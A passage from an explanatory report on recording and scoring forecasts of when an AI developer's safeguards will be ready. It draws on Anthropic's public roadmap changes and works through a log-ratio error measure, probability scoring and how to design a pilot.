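- the base estimate before any allowance, as a range with percentiles instead of a single date
- the planned scope, staff and computing power, and how much of the work AI would do
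- who made the estimate and whether they would gain from a particular answer
- every later change and the reason for it, with the original estimate still in place
- the result, as judged by someone outside the project, including the date and reason if the project ended early

Anthropic already publishes part of this record. Its roadmap lists changes to its goals and its archive keeps the earlier versions, so outsiders can tell that one goal finished on 30 September was originally due on 15 May. Anthropic also stated its confidence in several goals. It was highly confident about the data report and about starting its security projects, and did both within a few days of their target dates. It had moderate confidence in the search for weaknesses, which finished early, and in most of the goal for Claude's training and behaviour, which it later retired. Percentages would be more useful, because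 nobody can calculate whether "moderate confidence" was justified.

The archive also shows why someone other than the developer should judge the results. Anthropic considers that it "broadly achieved" the first phase of its secure research environment, although it did not focus on the physical security controls in the original description. An outside judge might have agreed or recorded a partial result.

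### How to score a pilot

Before the pilot begins, the developer should fix the reference class, the uplift and the scoring rule, so that it cannot choose whichever combination turns out best. A suitable measure of error for dates is:

error = |ln(actual duration ÷ forecast duration)|

This treats a project that takes twice as long as forecast the same as one that takes half as long. The table applies it to four hypothetical safeguards, each with a base estimate of 10 months and a corrected estimate of 15.4 months.

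| Actual duration (months) | Error of base estimate | Error of corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.00 | 0.43 |
| 12 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| 15 | 0.41 | 0.03 |
| 24 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| Average | 0.37 | 0.29 |

The base estimate is closer for the first two projects and the corrected estimate for the last two. The corrected estimates have a lower average error because the correction helps more on the projects with long delays than it hurts on those that finished on time. By this measure, a 54% uplift improves a forecast only if the project overruns by more than 24% (√1.54 − 1). If the developer's projects are like those in the international software data, where half had no overrun, the uplift would make most of the developer's forecasts worse.

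The developer should also score the probability that the safeguards will be ready before the capability. Suppose its own team estimates 80%, the corrected forecast is 40%, and the safeguards arrive late. The squared errors are 0.64 and 0.16, so the corrected forecast did better. Averaging these errors over many forecasts shows which probabilities were more useful. When the developer is deciding whether to release a model, scoring these probabilities matters more than scoring the dates.

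In the first phase, an analyst could calculate the corrected estimates without telling the teams or the approver. Since nobody could respond to the correction, this would test whether old errors predict new ones. In the second phase, the developer could choose half the projects at random and tell their teams in advance that the approver will use corrected dates. If those teams submit clearly lower base estimates than the others for similar work, they are probably offsetting the uplift.

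The pilot would need a fairly large number of projects. With 40 independent projects, the corrected estimate would have to be closer to the actual outcome than the original estimate for at least 27 of them for chance to be an unlikely explanation (p < 0.05). If the correction really improves 70% of forecasts, the pilot would have about a 70% chance of showing it. At the rate that Anthropic finished its first six public goals, finishing 40 would take about four years, and by then the early ones might be a poor guide to current work. Several developers could pool their internal projects to finish sooner, though projects delayed by the same shortage of computing power would not count as independent.

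A successful correction could also look like a failure in the second phase. Suppose the approver sees the corrected estimate of 15.4 months and gives the safeguards team more staff, and the team finishes in 11. The base estimate of 10 months now looks more accurate than the corrected one, even though it would have been far too short without the extra staff. The developer should therefore judge accuracy mainly from the first phase, and use the second to count how often the corrected date led the approver to add staff, start work earlier or delay a release.
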